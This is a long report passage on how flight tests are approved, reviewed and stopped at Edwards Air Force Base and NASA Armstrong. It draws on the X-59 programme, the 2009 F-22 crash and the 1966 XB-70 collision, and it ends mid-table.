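Reviewers may not withhold their signatures in protest, because according to Demsher a signature shows that they took part in the review, not necessarily that they agree. A reviewer who objects writes a coordination comment, which becomes part of the test package. The team normally has to answer it in writing. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the reviewer can add to the comment and leave it unresolved. The chair can also let anyone else with a relevant technical or safety concern write a coordination comment.

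The 412th Test Wing requires the approving official to review all the comments before signing and to rule on any that remain unresolved. So a lone objector can't block a test, just as Pete Everest couldn't stop production of the F-100, but the official can't easily claim afterwards not to have known about the objection.

This route works only if reviewers use it. The wing reasonably asks them to try to resolve issues with the team before submitting a comment, but this may lead them to settle for a vague compromise. A written objection that goes to a senior commander also puts the reviewer's working relationships at risk, particularly if the reviewer is a junior engineer who will work with the same team next year.

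### Why the decision belongs to an interested party

According to Demsher, the commander or director who approves a LOW risk test must own the mission, be responsible for its success and be able to direct resources. This condition comes from an October 2024 email in which the Center's test safety office clarified who could sign.

The case for letting the mission's owner decide is that accepting a risk means weighing the danger of the fighter's test against the value of knowing how the aircraft behaves, and a safety reviewer is responsible only for the danger. A reviewer with a veto might reject useful tests because nobody would blame the reviewer for what the Air Force never learned. The mission's owner can also reduce the risk, for example by paying for more simulator time or accepting a month's delay. And if the aircraft crashes, everyone knows who accepted the risk. Responsibility would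 be less clear if a board had a veto, because the commander could point to the board's approval.

The Air Force's own definition of independence supports an argument against giving commanders the authority to decide. A commander who answers for a mission's success has professional standing at stake in the test. That would disqualify the commander from reviewing the test on the safety board, yet at the LOW level it qualifies the commander to overrule the board. Commanders also decide late. In Demsher's schedule, approval comes between 14 and 3 days before the first test, when the crew is probably ready and a refusal would be embarrassing and expensive.

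The approval ladder partly addresses this objection. As the risk rises, the decision moves to someone who oversees more projects and probably cares less about a delay to the fighter. But even a wing commander will hear from customers who want results. The ladder also fails if the board underrates the risk, because the decision then stays with the person closest to the project.

The arrangement seems defensible for most tests, because the person who decides can be held accountable, and independent people set the rating and put their objections in writing. It is weakest when a commander badly wants a test that the board has advised against, because nobody outside the chain of command can veto it. A more senior commander could presumably intervene, but would have to notice the problem and overrule a subordinate who had already signed the approval.

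### Accelerated programmes

The wing commander can designate a test as accelerated or as part of a test surge, which gives it priority over other programmes. The team must still produce every document and complete every review, but it can compress the steps. According to the 412th Test Wing, teams typically combine the technical and safety boards, then hold an approval briefing to get the signature.

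This fits awkwardly with the rule that combined boards are for simpler or lower-risk tests. An urgent programme may well involve a new weapon or a modification that few people understand, and its reviewers would lose the time between meetings when they most needed it. The chair must still confirm that everyone has had enough time to read the papers, and can pause the review, but a pause would slow a programme that the wing commander has just ordered people to speed up.

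Under the 2024 delegation, the same commander can also accept the risk of an accelerated HIGH risk test. One person would then decide both how fast the review should go and whether its result is good enough. When a subordinate has approval authority, the wing commander may still ask for a briefing. This adds an experienced person's judgment, but the subordinate will also be well aware of what the commander wants.

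### When a test surprises the team

An official approves a test on the basis of what the team knew at the time, and the first flights may show that some of it was wrong. Results worse than predicted are only one kind of unexpected test event, the Air Force Test Center's term for a surprise that affects the safety of continuing. The Center also lists:

- unplanned damage to the aircraft or support equipment
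- exceeding a safety limit
- a hazard that occurs more often than expected
- a hazard that occurs because the planned precautions failed
- a hazard whose causes nobody fully understands

Suppose the fighter yaws twice as much as predicted at 30 degrees. The team must put the test on hold as soon as it suspects an unexpected event, and consult a test safety officer who is independent of the project. If the officer confirms the event, the affected test points stay on hold. Unrelated points, such as a check of the radar in level flight, can continue if the team and the officer both agree. At Edwards, the team must enter a confirmed event in the wing's tracking system within one working day.

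To resume, the team writes an amendment to the safety plan that describes the event, what is known of its causes, and how testing will continue. Independent reviewers examine the amendment, and the chair can reconvene the whole board. Only the official who approved the test, or someone more senior, can then lift the hold. If the yaw means the risk has risen from MEDIUM to HIGH, the decision goes to the approver for HIGH risk. That approver must also sign off on any later reduction in the rating, so the team can't lower it to get an easier signature.

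The rule makes stopping much easier than restarting, which is sensible because an unnecessary flight can destroy an aircraft, while holding unnecessarily usually wastes some time and money. It also means that people who have just watched a flight go wrong, and may be eager to explain the problem away, don't decide whether to restart.

It depends on the team recognising the event and admitting to it. A broken part is a clear case, but people can disagree about whether a result is "worse than predicted" when every reading is still within limits. A team may also blame its instruments. Demsher doesn't count a reading that appeared to exceed a limit only because of a calibration error. That is fair if the team has established the error, but risky if it has only assumed one.

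The Center accepts an amendment that explains what happened through "either analysis or hypothesis", since engineers sometimes can't find a cause without flying again. For the fighter, the team might propose returning to 26 degrees and advancing by half a degree at a time, with a limit on yaw at each point. The official would then be accepting the risk of a test that the team understands less well than it thought it did at the first signature.

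## How NASA's Armstrong center clears a research aircraft to fly

NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center is on Edwards Air Force Base, but its aircraft don't go through the Air Force's approval process. NASA's *SCI 236 AGARDograph Part Two* explains that federal law lets the agency certify its own aircraft as airworthy, separately from the military and the Federal Aviation Administration. Many of the aircraft Armstrong tests are one of a kind, so its reviewers have to judge whether the aircraft is fit to fly as well as whether the test is safe.

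For larger projects, the Center Director decides whether an aircraft can fly on the advice of the Airworthiness and Flight Safety Review Board, a standing board of the center's senior managers. The most detailed public account of how the board works is Armstrong Flight Research Center's guide for reviewers and project teams, *Airworthiness and Flight Safety Review, Independent Review, Technical Brief, and Mini-Tech Brief*.

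### The standing board

The center's chief engineer chairs the board. The other members are the chief pilot, the aviation safety officer and the directors of flight operations, research and engineering, safety and mission assurance, mission operations, and programs and projects. The Center Director appoints them all.

The director of programs and projects is a surprising member, because that directorate manages the projects under review. Other directors have ties to the projects too, since NASA says a project's chief engineer typically comes from research and engineering and its operations engineer from flight operations. The Air Force's rule against vested interests would probably exclude some of these directors from a safety board. But the directors control the center's engineers and pilots, so they can get a problem fixed, and each has other projects to think about.

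There are four levels of review:

| Who reviews the project | Who clears it |
|---|---|
| The chief engineer alone | The chief engineer |
| The chief engineer with two to four experts from outside the project | The chief engineer, if the experts agree |
| The full board, after a presentation by the project team | The Center Director, on the board's recommendation |
| The full board, after a report from a separate team of independent experts | The Center Director, on the board's recommendation |

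The chief engineer consults the board and the project team, then chooses the level by considering the project's complexity, importance, visibility and residual risk. A chief engineer who wrongly thinks a project is simple could be the only person who reviews it in any depth. At an Air Force center, by contrast, even the shortcut for tests with NEGLIGIBLE risk needs two reviewers who agree on the rating.

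### Reviewers from outside the project

The independent experts at the fourth level form a Flight Readiness Review Board, which exists only for that project. The chief engineer typically convenes one for a new programme with significant risk, a major modification, a new phase of testing, or a plan to exceed a limit the standing board approved earlier. The experts start when the project is about two-thirds to three-quarters through its ground checks. By then there is evidence to examine, but design changes have probably become expensive.

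The chair is a senior Armstrong engineer, and the remaining reviewers can come from other NASA centers, universities or companies. They examine the design, the software, the wind tunnel and simulator results and the hazard analyses, and they can run their own simulations. Armstrong wants them free of "over familiarity" with the project, but it also encourages the project team to invite them to its meetings. These aims conflict somewhat, because a reviewer who attends every meeting will hear about problems early but may also start to share the team's hopes for the aircraft.

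The experts can't direct the project's work. Their written report lists anything unsatisfactory, the restrictions they want, and the hazards the Center Director would have to accept. Any member who disagrees with the majority must submit a minority report. The chair may sign for an absent member, but must state that the member agreed or has filed a minority report. This makes it harder for a chair to present a divided board as unanimous.

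The standing board similarly bases its recommendation to the Center Director on general agreement, and its members must either resolve each major objection or attach a minority report. A dissenter can inform the decision but not block it, as with the Air Force's coordination comments. The guide doesn't make clear whether an outside expert's minority report must reach the Center Director if the board thinks it has dealt with the objection.

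Other NASA centers use the same board names for different arrangements. Under NASA's *Airworthiness and Flight Review Process* (2021), which covers the Ames Research Center, the standing board can authorise a project or require changes, and the project manager must comply with its recommendations. But the Flight Readiness Review Board at Ames includes the mission manager or the principal investigator (the scientist in charge). Ames's standing board therefore has more power than Armstrong's, and its readiness board is less independent.

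### A briefing before each flight

Once the standing board has made its recommendation, the project team presents a technical brief, or tech brief, before each research flight. The chief engineer chairs this meeting too. The directors of flight operations, research and engineering, and safety and mission assurance must attend or send representatives. If any of the three offices is unrepresented, the project manager has to cancel the meeting. It can go ahead without the director of programs and projects.

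The team begins with the results of the last flight, including surprises that seem harmless. It then explains the flight plan, any change to the aircraft "no matter how small", and the risks it is knowingly taking. It also lists its go/no-go criteria and what it will do if one isn't met, such as dropping a manoeuvre or cancelling the flight. Afterwards, the directors and the chief engineer sign a flight request.

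In the guide, the chief engineer's signature is the approval to fly, but CJ Bixby, then the chief engineer, said in a NASA article that the request ultimately goes to the Center Director. Perhaps the Center Director signs for first flights and leaves later ones to the chief engineer.

At the tech brief, an Armstrong team normally has to show its data to people outside the project, whether or not it thinks anything went wrong. Armstrong therefore relies less than the Air Force does on a team recognising its own unexpected test events.

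However, one tech brief can cover a block of similar, low-risk flights. The team usually expands the envelope on the first flight, collects more data inside it on the others, and holds another full brief before expanding it further. Between flights in a block, the team can hold a "mini-tech" of less than 20 minutes on minor changes and recent results, sometimes just before the crew's briefing.

### Protecting the board from haste

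Armstrong Flight Research Center sets minimum intervals between the steps:

- The independent experts deliver their written report at least two working days before the standing board meets.
- At least three working days separate that meeting from the tech brief, so that the board can decide "without undue pressure".
- The tech brief takes place at least two working days before the flight, and preferably five.

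A project under the fullest review therefore can't fly until at least seven working days after the experts hand in their report. This is not long for a complex aircraft, but it prevents managers from learning of a serious problem while the crew is waiting to take off. The chief engineer can shorten the intervals for smaller projects and alter almost any rule about tech briefs for a special case, so the intervals guard against pressure from an impatient project manager but not against a chief engineer who is in a hurry.

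The public copy of the guide has an expiry date of 1 September 2023, and NASA doesn't seem to have published a newer one, though Armstrong may well have replaced it internally. The steps NASA announced for its X-59 aircraft in 2024 match the guide's, so the outline is probably still right, even if details such as the intervals have changed.

### Technical authority and who pays for it

The chief engineer's position resembles a NASA-wide arrangement called technical authority, which NASA created after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that the shuttle programme was responsible for its schedule and costs but could also waive its own technical requirements. A manager who was running late could approve an exception to save time. The board recommended giving control of requirements and waivers to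 a separate authority that had no responsibility for schedule or cost and was funded directly by NASA headquarters.

NASA responded by setting up separate lines of authority for engineering, safety and health, alongside the managers who run its projects. It funds them separately so that a project manager can't cut the budget of an engineer who keeps objecting.

Armstrong partly follows this idea. The project manager manages the schedule and budget, and NASA describes the center's chief engineer as the independent authority for airworthiness, flight safety and mission success. Responsibility for mission success complicates the job because it gives the chief engineer a reason to let the research continue. Bixby also said the chief engineer's main focus was helping projects get through the review process. That help is useful, but it is in tension with the chief engineer's role as chair of the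 board that judges the result.

The reporting lines don't separate the roles completely either. The Center Director is responsible for flight safety and also leads the center whose projects need to fly. Engineers on a Flight Readiness Review Board may work for one of the directors on the standing board, and will still do so after the review. Armstrong tells these engineers to stay independent of their managers while they serve, and tells the managers to give them enough time for the work, but it does little to protect an engineer whose manager resents what they wrote.

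If the independent experts need to hire a consultant, the project pays, so a project short of money has a reason to argue that another opinion is unnecessary. The sums are probably small compared with the cost of an X-plane, but the Columbia board wanted to avoid this kind of dependence.

NASA headquarters audits Armstrong's process, and a NASA review checklist covers whether a center's flight operations organisation has enough "strength and authority". These audits might reveal a weak system, but they don't determine whether a particular aircraft should fly.

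### How much risk is acceptable

Like the Air Force, Armstrong rates hazards by severity and probability. It uses one matrix for harm to people and another for loss of equipment or the mission. The rating determines which managers must accept the risk. In the equipment matrix, an unplanned loss of control counts as catastrophic even if the pilot recovers.

The probability categories also reflect how good the controls are. For example, a hazard is "Remote" if its controls have only minor limitations or uncertainties, and "Occasional" if these are moderate. This seems better than the Air Force's percentages, because engineers can at least examine the limits of a control such as a spin chute.

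None of this determines when a risk is too high. NASA's Office of the Chief Engineer looked into the question around 2017, when NASA was returning to piloted X-planes after almost 30 years. Hirshorn and Kemmerly's *An Investigation of Risk Management Approaches for NASA Piloted X-Plane Projects* compared procedures from across NASA with a military airworthiness handbook and found that none was fully appropriate for experimental aircraft, though many had useful parts.

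NASA had written some of these procedures for spacecraft and others for low-risk research. Nearly 40% of the criteria in the military handbook didn't apply to the aircraft that became the X-59. People inside NASA also disagreed about how to classify an X-plane. Some wanted the class with the lowest tolerance for risk, because the aircraft would carry a pilot and attract attention, and others wanted the class with the highest tolerance, because it was research. Hirshorn and Kemmerly considered Armstrong's guide useful as advice but noted that it contains no objective criteria for reviewers and no statement of what risk is acceptable.

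They recommended that everyone involved agree on acceptable risk early, around the time of the concept review, and that NASA clearly define who can accept it. They suggested that the Armstrong director have that authority for flight risks in the center's own test range. Both recommendations seem sensible. Agreeing early matters because a team that has already built an aircraft will find it hard to conclude that the risk was too high.

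In practice, Armstrong relies on experience. Bradford Neal, who chaired the standing board for the X-59, told NASA that such a board has "a couple hundred years' worth of flight test experience" and that its members have often seen something similar before. Experience is a reasonable basis for judgment, but it is less useful for a new combination of parts. Familiarity can also make people underrate a hazard, as the loss of the X-31 at the same center in 1995 suggests.

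### The X-59

The X-59 is a research aircraft that Lockheed Martin designed to fly faster than sound while making a quiet thump instead of a loud boom. Its landing gear comes from an F-16, its canopy from a T-38 trainer and its control stick from an F-117. Neal said none of the aircraft's systems had "ever worked and played together before", according to AIN's *NASA Completes Initial Review Toward X-59 Supersonic Flight*.

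The X-59 went through the fourth level of review, with a larger team of independent experts than usual and extra members on the standing board. Neal chaired the board as senior technical adviser to the Center Director, so Bixby, whose job included helping projects through the review process, didn't have to chair the board as well.

The Flight Readiness Review Board finished its work in May 2024. Cathy Bahm, the project manager, told NASA that the review was "not a pass-fail" and that her team would resolve the actions it received. Her description is accurate because the board advises and doesn't decide, so the review's value depends on whether the team deals with those actions. Under Armstrong's guide, the project manager must report on open items before the standing board meets, and the experts should attend the first tech brief to confirm that the team has closed them.

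Executive Gov (2024) reported that the standing board would then send its recommendation to the Center Director. AIN expected this review to involve senior leaders from several NASA centers and from Lockheed Martin, which had expertise to offer but also a financial interest in the result. NASA doesn't seem to have published the findings of this review or the tech brief. Presumably the aircraft passed both, but outsiders can't tell which risks the Center Director accepted or whether anyone filed a minority report.

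The first flight took place on 28 October 2025 and was deliberately undemanding. The pilot kept the landing gear down throughout, and the aircraft reached only 230 mph and about 12,000 feet, as NASA described. The team then expanded the envelope:

| Date | Speed and altitude reached |
|---|---|
| By early June 2026 | Mach 0.95 and 43,000 feet, after 15 flights |
| 5 June 2026 | First flight faster than sound |
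| 12 June 2026 | Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, the intended cruising conditions |
| By late October 2026 | Mach 1.53 and more than 56,000 feet, after more than 40 flights |

These figures come from Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026), Hatfield's *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time* (2026), Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026) and AIN's *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary* (2026).

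The X-59's subsonic flights showed why Armstrong wants to hear about small changes. Some manoeuvres set off cockpit alerts, and the team planned to adjust the thresholds before going supersonic, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA prepares X-59 for first supersonic flight after completing subsonic testing*. NASA and Lockheed Martin said the alerts hadn't affected safety, and such adjustments are routine. But raising a threshold can suppress a useful warning, so it makes sense for people outside the project to ask why the old setting was wrong.

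By the start of October, the X-59 had made six flights in one week, which NASA (2026) called a record for the aircraft. The team could not have held a full tech brief between flights if it had to wait two working days after every brief. It probably used a block brief with mini-techs, unless the rules have changed since the 2023 guide. That would be reasonable if the flights were similar and low-risk, but at that pace the engineers had much less time to study each flight before the next.

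Lockheed Martin owned the aircraft during all these flights. NASA took ownership on 18 November 2026, after an acceptance review that was part of closing out the contract (D'Urso, 2026, *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 QueSST After Acceptance Review*). Armstrong's flight reviews apply whenever the center has any responsibility for flight safety, regardless of who owns the aircraft. The team plans to keep expanding the envelope while it prepares to measure the sound of the thump. Under the guide, a new phase that the standing board hasn't yet approved would typically require another Flight Readiness Review Board.

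## Who can stop a test in progress

Review boards and commanders do most of their work before takeoff. During the flight, the pilot and a team on the ground decide whether to continue, sometimes within seconds. Edwards Air Force Base's *Test Control and Conduct* (2019), instruction 99-105, sets the rules for tests that the 412th Test Wing runs. Demsher still listed this edition as current in February 2025.

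### Inside the control room

During envelope expansion, sensors on the aircraft measure structural loads, engine pressures and other quantities. A radio link called telemetry sends the readings to the control room, where each discipline engineer watches the data for one subject, such as structures or flight controls. The engineers warn the test conductor when a reading approaches a limit or a sensor stops working. After each test point, they recommend whether to repeat it or move on.

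The conductor does most of the talking to the pilot, but the test director can speak to the pilot directly in an emergency. On a simple mission, one person can do both jobs. The engineers hear the radio traffic and can talk to the conductor, but they may have no radio of their own. Under the industry guidelines in the Society of Flight Test Engineers' *Telemetry Control Room and Radio Communications*, the radio operator makes the radio call for them. This keeps the radio clear, but it adds a step between the person who sees the problem and the pilot who has to act.

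### Three stop calls

Edwards Air Force Base defines the calls as follows, although teams can amend them in their own plans:

| Call | Meaning | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Terminate | Continuing will not achieve the desired results | Stops the test manoeuvre |
| Abort | The aircraft will exceed a planned limit for the manoeuvre | Starts the planned recovery immediately |
| Knock-it-off | A dangerous situation is developing | All crews stop manoeuvring, establish safe flight, separate their flight paths and find out where everyone is |

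In the high angle of attack test from the earlier example, the conductor might call "terminate" if the fighter's speed drifted too far for the data to be useful. The call would be "abort" if the nose was about to pass the maximum planned angle, and "knock-it-off" if a stray aircraft entered the test area, a danger the test card may not have a limit for.

Teams testing weapons or remotely piloted aircraft don't use "terminate" in this sense. In weapons testing, range controllers use the word for ending the flight of a drone or weapon, sometimes by destroying it.

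### Who may call and who may recommend

The test pilot can stop a test point or the whole mission for any safety reason. The test director can do the same if safety is at risk or the data may be invalid. The conductor can stop a test point for either reason. Anyone else in the crew or control room can recommend that the conductor stop a test point.

The Edwards Air Force Base instruction should be clearer about whether engineers can stop a test. One passage allows "test team personnel" to make additional calls directing the crew to stop and recover when safety requires it. A structures engineer who sees a wing load rising dangerously could read this as permission to call an abort, or could conclude from another passage that the conductor must decide.

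The 53rd Wing, a different Air Force unit, tests equipment for operational use. Its *Complex Test Mission Preparation and Control* (2021) allows anyone in the crew or control room to abort a test if safety of flight is a concern, though "knock-it-off" is normally for aircrew only. This rule seems better for an emergency, even though several people calling at once could confuse a pilot, because waiting for the conductor to agree could lead to the loss of the aircraft, while an unnecessary abort usually means losing one test point.

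Continuing a test takes more agreement than stopping it. The engineers give their recommendation, the conductor clears the next point, the director has the final say on which option to fly, and the pilot can still refuse. The conductor can make small changes to a card during the flight, such as moving a point up 5,000 feet to avoid clouds, but can't change anything that affects safety of flight.

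The power to stop a test is therefore more widely held in the control room than on the review boards, but most people who have it belong to the test team. The director is responsible for the technical quality of the test as well as its safety. The main person outside the team with this power is the range safety officer, who answers to the wing commander and the chief of safety. This officer can cancel or end a mission that threatens people or property, and can order the destruction of an errant unmanned vehicle. But the officer's job is to protect the general public, and a test can be very dangerous for its pilot without endangering anyone on the ground.

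A call to stop a test of a piloted aircraft works only if the pilot hears it and can carry it out. In tests of remotely piloted aircraft, the remote pilot or the chase crew may take control for safety reasons without the control room's agreement.

### Events that end a test

Edwards Air Force Base requires the team to end the test or flight if any of these things happens:

- The control room can no longer monitor a safety parameter named in the safety plan.
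- The data indicate that the aircraft may exceed a limit on the next test point or manoeuvre.
- The aircraft exceeds one of its limits.
- Something unexpected happens that, in the opinion of the pilot or test director, compromises safety.

The second rule stops a test before anything has gone wrong. If a wing load reaches 70%, 80% and then 91% of its limit over three test points, the next point would probably exceed the limit, so the team must stop.

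The U.S. Air Force (2022) adds other reasons for crews to end a test event, including radio failure, leaving the assigned airspace, and losing track of the situation around them. Teams also agree on a fuel level at which testing ends and the aircraft returns to base. The USAF Test Pilot School's *Multiservice Codes Applicable to Flight Test* describes this decision as automatic.

These rules are automatic in that they leave the team no choice, but somebody must first recognise the condition. The last item on the Edwards list still depends on an opinion. In the base's F-16 training film, the unsteady burner pressure might not have broken any numerical limit, so the test director needed to hear from the engineer who had noticed it.

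### A time budget for a dive

The time available for a call is easiest to work out for a dive. In *Time Safety Margin*, Gray (2016) explains a measure he devised as chief test pilot at the Air Force's Test Pilot School. The time safety margin is the number of seconds an aircraft could continue along the most dangerous flight path in the manoeuvre before the planned recovery would fail to clear the ground. Planners assume the worst combination of speed, height and dive angle that the test card allows. They don't subtract the pull-out time from the margin, because the last safe moment to begin the pull-out already allows for the height lost during it.

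Gray's figures imply that an aircraft diving at 40 degrees and Mach 0.9, with a planned 5 g pull-out, loses about 640 feet per second and must begin the pull-out at least 2,300 feet above the ground. An eight-second margin therefore corresponds to a height of about 7,400 feet, and a four-second margin to about 4,900 feet.

The times below are assumptions chosen for illustration:

| Step | Engineer sees an unexpected problem | Conductor calls at a planned height | Pilot notices |
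|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry reaches the display | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | – |
| Someone recognises the problem | 1.5 s | – | 1.0 s |
| Engineer tells the conductor | 1.0 s | – | – |
| Conductor makes the radio call | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | – |
| Pilot reacts | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| **Total before the pull-out** | **5.0 s** | **2.5 s** | **2.0 s** |

With an eight-second margin, the engineer's warning leaves three seconds to spare. The pilot starts the pull-out at about 4,200 feet, takes about six more seconds to level off, and clears the ground by about 1,900 feet. With a four-second margin, the same warning arrives a second too late, but a call at a planned height could still work because the conductor is waiting for one number and already knows what to say.

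The U.S. Air Force sets its requirements according to the margin:

| Margin | Who prompts the recovery | Usual risk level |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds or more | Pilot | LOW |
| 4 to 8 seconds | Pilot | LOW |
| 2.5 to 4 seconds | Pilot, with one backup | LOW to MEDIUM |
| 1.5 to 2.5 seconds | Pilot, with two backups | MEDIUM to HIGH |
| Under 1.5 seconds | Pilot, with two backups and a cockpit cue that counts down to the recovery | HIGH |

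When the margin is below eight seconds, Edwards Air Force Base requires extra entries on the test card, including the worst-case dive angle, bank angle, airspeed, g and altitude used to calculate the margin, and in some cases the height of the terrain. The crew and control room can then see which conditions the calculation allowed for.

A backup can be a crew member, someone in the chase aircraft or someone in the control room. The Air Force requires backups only below four seconds. Given the assumed times, a warning about an unexpected problem would come too late there, so backups make sense only if they are watching for a planned recovery point. Below 1.5 seconds, the Air Force doesn't count a human backup to the cockpit cue as reducing the risk. A pilot following the cue can begin the recovery on time, or an automatic system can fly it, but a pilot who waits to notice a problem would probably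 be too late.

Some evidence supports the boundaries. Gray took the three lower ones from F-16 tests of a system that automatically pulls an aircraft away from the ground, for which an earlier team had researched human reaction times. Later, qualified fighter pilots flew weapons delivery patterns in a T-38 trainer. They were uncomfortable with a four-second margin, and none went below three seconds without recovering earlier than planned. The eight-second boundary relies more on judgment. Gray's colleagues considered ten seconds, then chose eight after looking at several training programmes.

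When a dive is still getting steeper, each second of delay can also use up more than a second of margin, so a control room team that waits to be sure may lose its chance to help. In one of Gray's examples, an aircraft in a 5-degree dive at Mach 0.9 has a margin of eight seconds. If the pilot dives 10 degrees too steeply from the same height, the margin falls to 1.4 seconds. The same error in a 70-degree dive leaves 6.6 seconds.

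### The F-22 crash of 2009

Gray developed the measure after the death of David Cooley, an F-22 test pilot, on 25 March 2009. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2009) describes a well-monitored flight, with a test director, a conductor and several engineers receiving telemetry and an open microphone connecting them to the cockpit. The chase aircraft, an F-16, was too slow to keep up and flew as much as 12 miles behind.

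In the last of three similar manoeuvres, Cooley rolled upside down at Mach 1.6 and pulled into a dive. He reached the test conditions at 22,800 feet above sea level. The investigators concluded that he then became absorbed in fighting the effects of high g on his body and lost awareness of the dive. The aircraft's nose dropped to 83 degrees below the horizon before he began to roll upright at 14,880 feet. He ejected at 7,486 feet and died from his injuries.

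If the aircraft descended at an average of 1,400 feet per second, it took just under six seconds to fall from the test conditions to the point where Cooley began to roll. A warning that took five seconds to reach him would have arrived less than a second before he acted on his own, and he might not have been able to respond any sooner. An automatic recovery system would have had a better chance of responding in time.

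The control room also needed to know how steep and how low a dive could get before an engineer had to call an abort. According to Gray, a 9 g recovery from a vertical dive at Mach 1.6 takes about 13,000 feet, which surprised most of the people who examined the accident. Before the crash, nobody had been particularly concerned about what would happen if a pilot kept pulling through the vertical. Afterwards, the center's leaders told the F-22 team to define abort dive angles and recovery altitudes for every diving test point.

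Published accounts of a call from the ground that saved a test aircraft are hard to find. Such calls may not be rare, though, because a successful one prevents the accident that would have led to a public report.

### Why calls come late or not at all

The words used to stop a test can cause confusion. The Society of Flight Test Engineers uses "knock it off" as a routine call for a test that isn't producing useful data and "abort" for emergencies. At Edwards, "knock-it-off" signals danger, so a pilot used to the society's terms could take an urgent call from an Edwards control room for a routine one. The USAF Test Pilot School's *Flight Test Brevity Codes* warns that the meanings of the three stop calls are "often in contention" and advises teams to practise them before the flight. It also advises people to use the wrong stop call rather than say nothing, which is sensible because the crew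 normally stops the manoeuvre on hearing any of the three.

*Unsafe Communication*, a guide that applies Nancy Leveson's work on unsafe control actions to radio calls, lists other failures: calls that people don't make, get wrong, make at the wrong time, or make too long or too short. For example, someone who holds down the transmit button may prevent another person from calling an abort, so test teams pause near the end of some countdowns to let others interrupt.

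A heavy workload can cause a pilot to miss a radio call during a difficult manoeuvre, or an engineer to miss a change in one reading while studying another. To reduce fatigue, Edwards Air Force Base requires 12 hours of rest and normally limits the working day to 12 hours. But a commander can extend the day to 14 hours, or to 18 if at least two people are monitoring the same set of readings. A second person helps, but both may be tired late in an 18-hour day.

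Rank probably matters too, although direct evidence from control rooms is scarce. The makers of the F-16 film evidently found it believable that an engineer would hesitate to interrupt the test director. The Air Force Test Center's *Test Control Personnel Training and Evaluation* (2018) places control room training under the Air Force's crew resource management programme, which encourages people to speak up whatever their position.

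Crews also want to finish the card before they run low on fuel. The USAF Test Pilot School lists late clearance as a typical error and warns that a crew may begin a manoeuvre before being cleared, to avoid wasting fuel and time. The next test point may then begin while an engineer is still deciding whether the last one was safe. The school doesn't report how often crews do this.

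## Chase aircraft and the XB-70 collision of 1966

A test pilot can see little of the outside of the aircraft, and telemetry covers only what engineers chose to measure. A second aircraft, called a chase aircraft, therefore accompanies riskier flights to observe. Chase pilots at Edwards Air Force Base clear the airspace, get into position for photographs, check over the test aircraft between test points and help in an emergency. But flying near another aircraft creates a risk of collision. On 8 June 1966, an F-104 hit the second XB-70, a prototype Mach 3 bomber, during a formation flight for publicity photographs, and two pilots died.

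### What a chase crew does

Between test points, the chase crew looks for smoke, leaks, loose panels and anything else that has changed. Some aircraft drain fluid overboard when nothing is wrong, so the crew needs to know what is normal. *Experimental and Engineering Test Operations*, a procedure on the Society of Experimental Test Pilots' safety site, requires chase pilots to walk around the test aircraft beforehand to learn where its drains and vents are and which parts might fail. It doesn't require them to be qualified to fly the aircraft.

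During a manoeuvre, the chase crew watches the test aircraft's height, speed and limits. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Flight Test Operations Procedures* (2022), the chase pilot must immediately warn the test pilot of any significant departure from the planned flight path, and must relay every call to stop. If the test aircraft needs an escort home, the chase aircraft must carry enough fuel to follow it until it stops on the runway, then fly another approach and land.

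The right distance for a chase aircraft depends on its task. An "area chase" only has to stay in the test area, keep in radio contact and be able to join up quickly. A safety chase flies in visual formation. On the X-59's first flight, NASA's F/A-18 moved to within a wingspan of the X-59, according to ASDNews' *NASA Chase Aircraft Ensures X-59's Safety in Flight* (2026), presumably so that the pilots could compare airspeed and altitude readings. The F/A-18's pilot, Jim Less, said that chase crews fly only as close as they need to.

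### Who requires chase, and what the chase pilot can stop

In the Air Force, either the safety review board or the commander who oversees flying, typically the operations group commander, can require a chase aircraft. The test wing at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida also requires a safety chase in certain cases, such as when a fighter drops live weapons or when a flight will exceed 600 knots or 6 g below 3,000 feet. Exceptions must go through the wing's test approval process.

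Manufacturers seem to give more of this decision to one person. GA&E's *Chase Aircraft and Helicopter Usage Criteria During RDT&E*, a contractor's procedure, requires chase on the first flight of a new model and makes it normal for hazardous work such as envelope expansion and spin tests. For other flights, the programme manager and project pilot decide, and the chief test pilot must agree. The company may fly without chase if the only concern is that a busy pilot won't notice other traffic, provided an observer on board has as good a view as the pilot.

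The test pilot normally leads the formation and tells the chase pilot where to fly. However, the U.S. Air Force requires crews to end the test event if the chase pilot loses sight of the test aircraft, except in an area chase. A chase pilot can therefore stop a test by reporting "I've lost you", without persuading anyone that the test is unsafe.

### How the photo flight got approved

By June 1966 the government had cancelled the B-70 as a bomber, and the two prototypes were research aircraft. The second was the better one, and NASA was about to use it to study problems facing a supersonic airliner. Joe Walker, NASA's chief research pilot, was going to fly it and had been flying chase partly to get to know the aircraft.

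The account by Merlin and colleagues draws on the official accident report. John Fritz, chief test pilot at General Electric, wanted pictures of five aircraft powered by the company's engines flying together. Colonel Joseph Cotton, the Air Force's XB-70 test director, agreed to schedule the photo session after a planned test flight. An official at North American, which built the XB-70, refused because the test schedule was tight. Cotton and Fritz lobbied for the session, and North American and Cotton's supervisor, Colonel Albert Cate, eventually approved it. Nobody asked higher headquarters, although the rules required it.

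The participants then arranged their flights under different descriptions:

| Aircraft | Crew | Basis for the flight |
|---|---|---|
| XB-70 | Al White of North American and Major Carl Cross | Scheduled test flight, with photographs afterwards |
| F-104 | Joe Walker, NASA | Chase flight, which Walker had authority to schedule; his superiors didn't know about the photographs |
| F-4 | Commander Jerome Skyrud, Navy | Routine training, in support of what the Navy assumed was an approved Air Force mission |
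| YF-5A | John Fritz, General Electric | Engine restart tests, which he never carried out |
| T-38 | Captain Peter Hoag, with Cotton in the back seat | Chase aircraft already scheduled for the XB-70 |
| Learjet | Clay Lacy, a charter pilot | General Electric's contract for the photographs |

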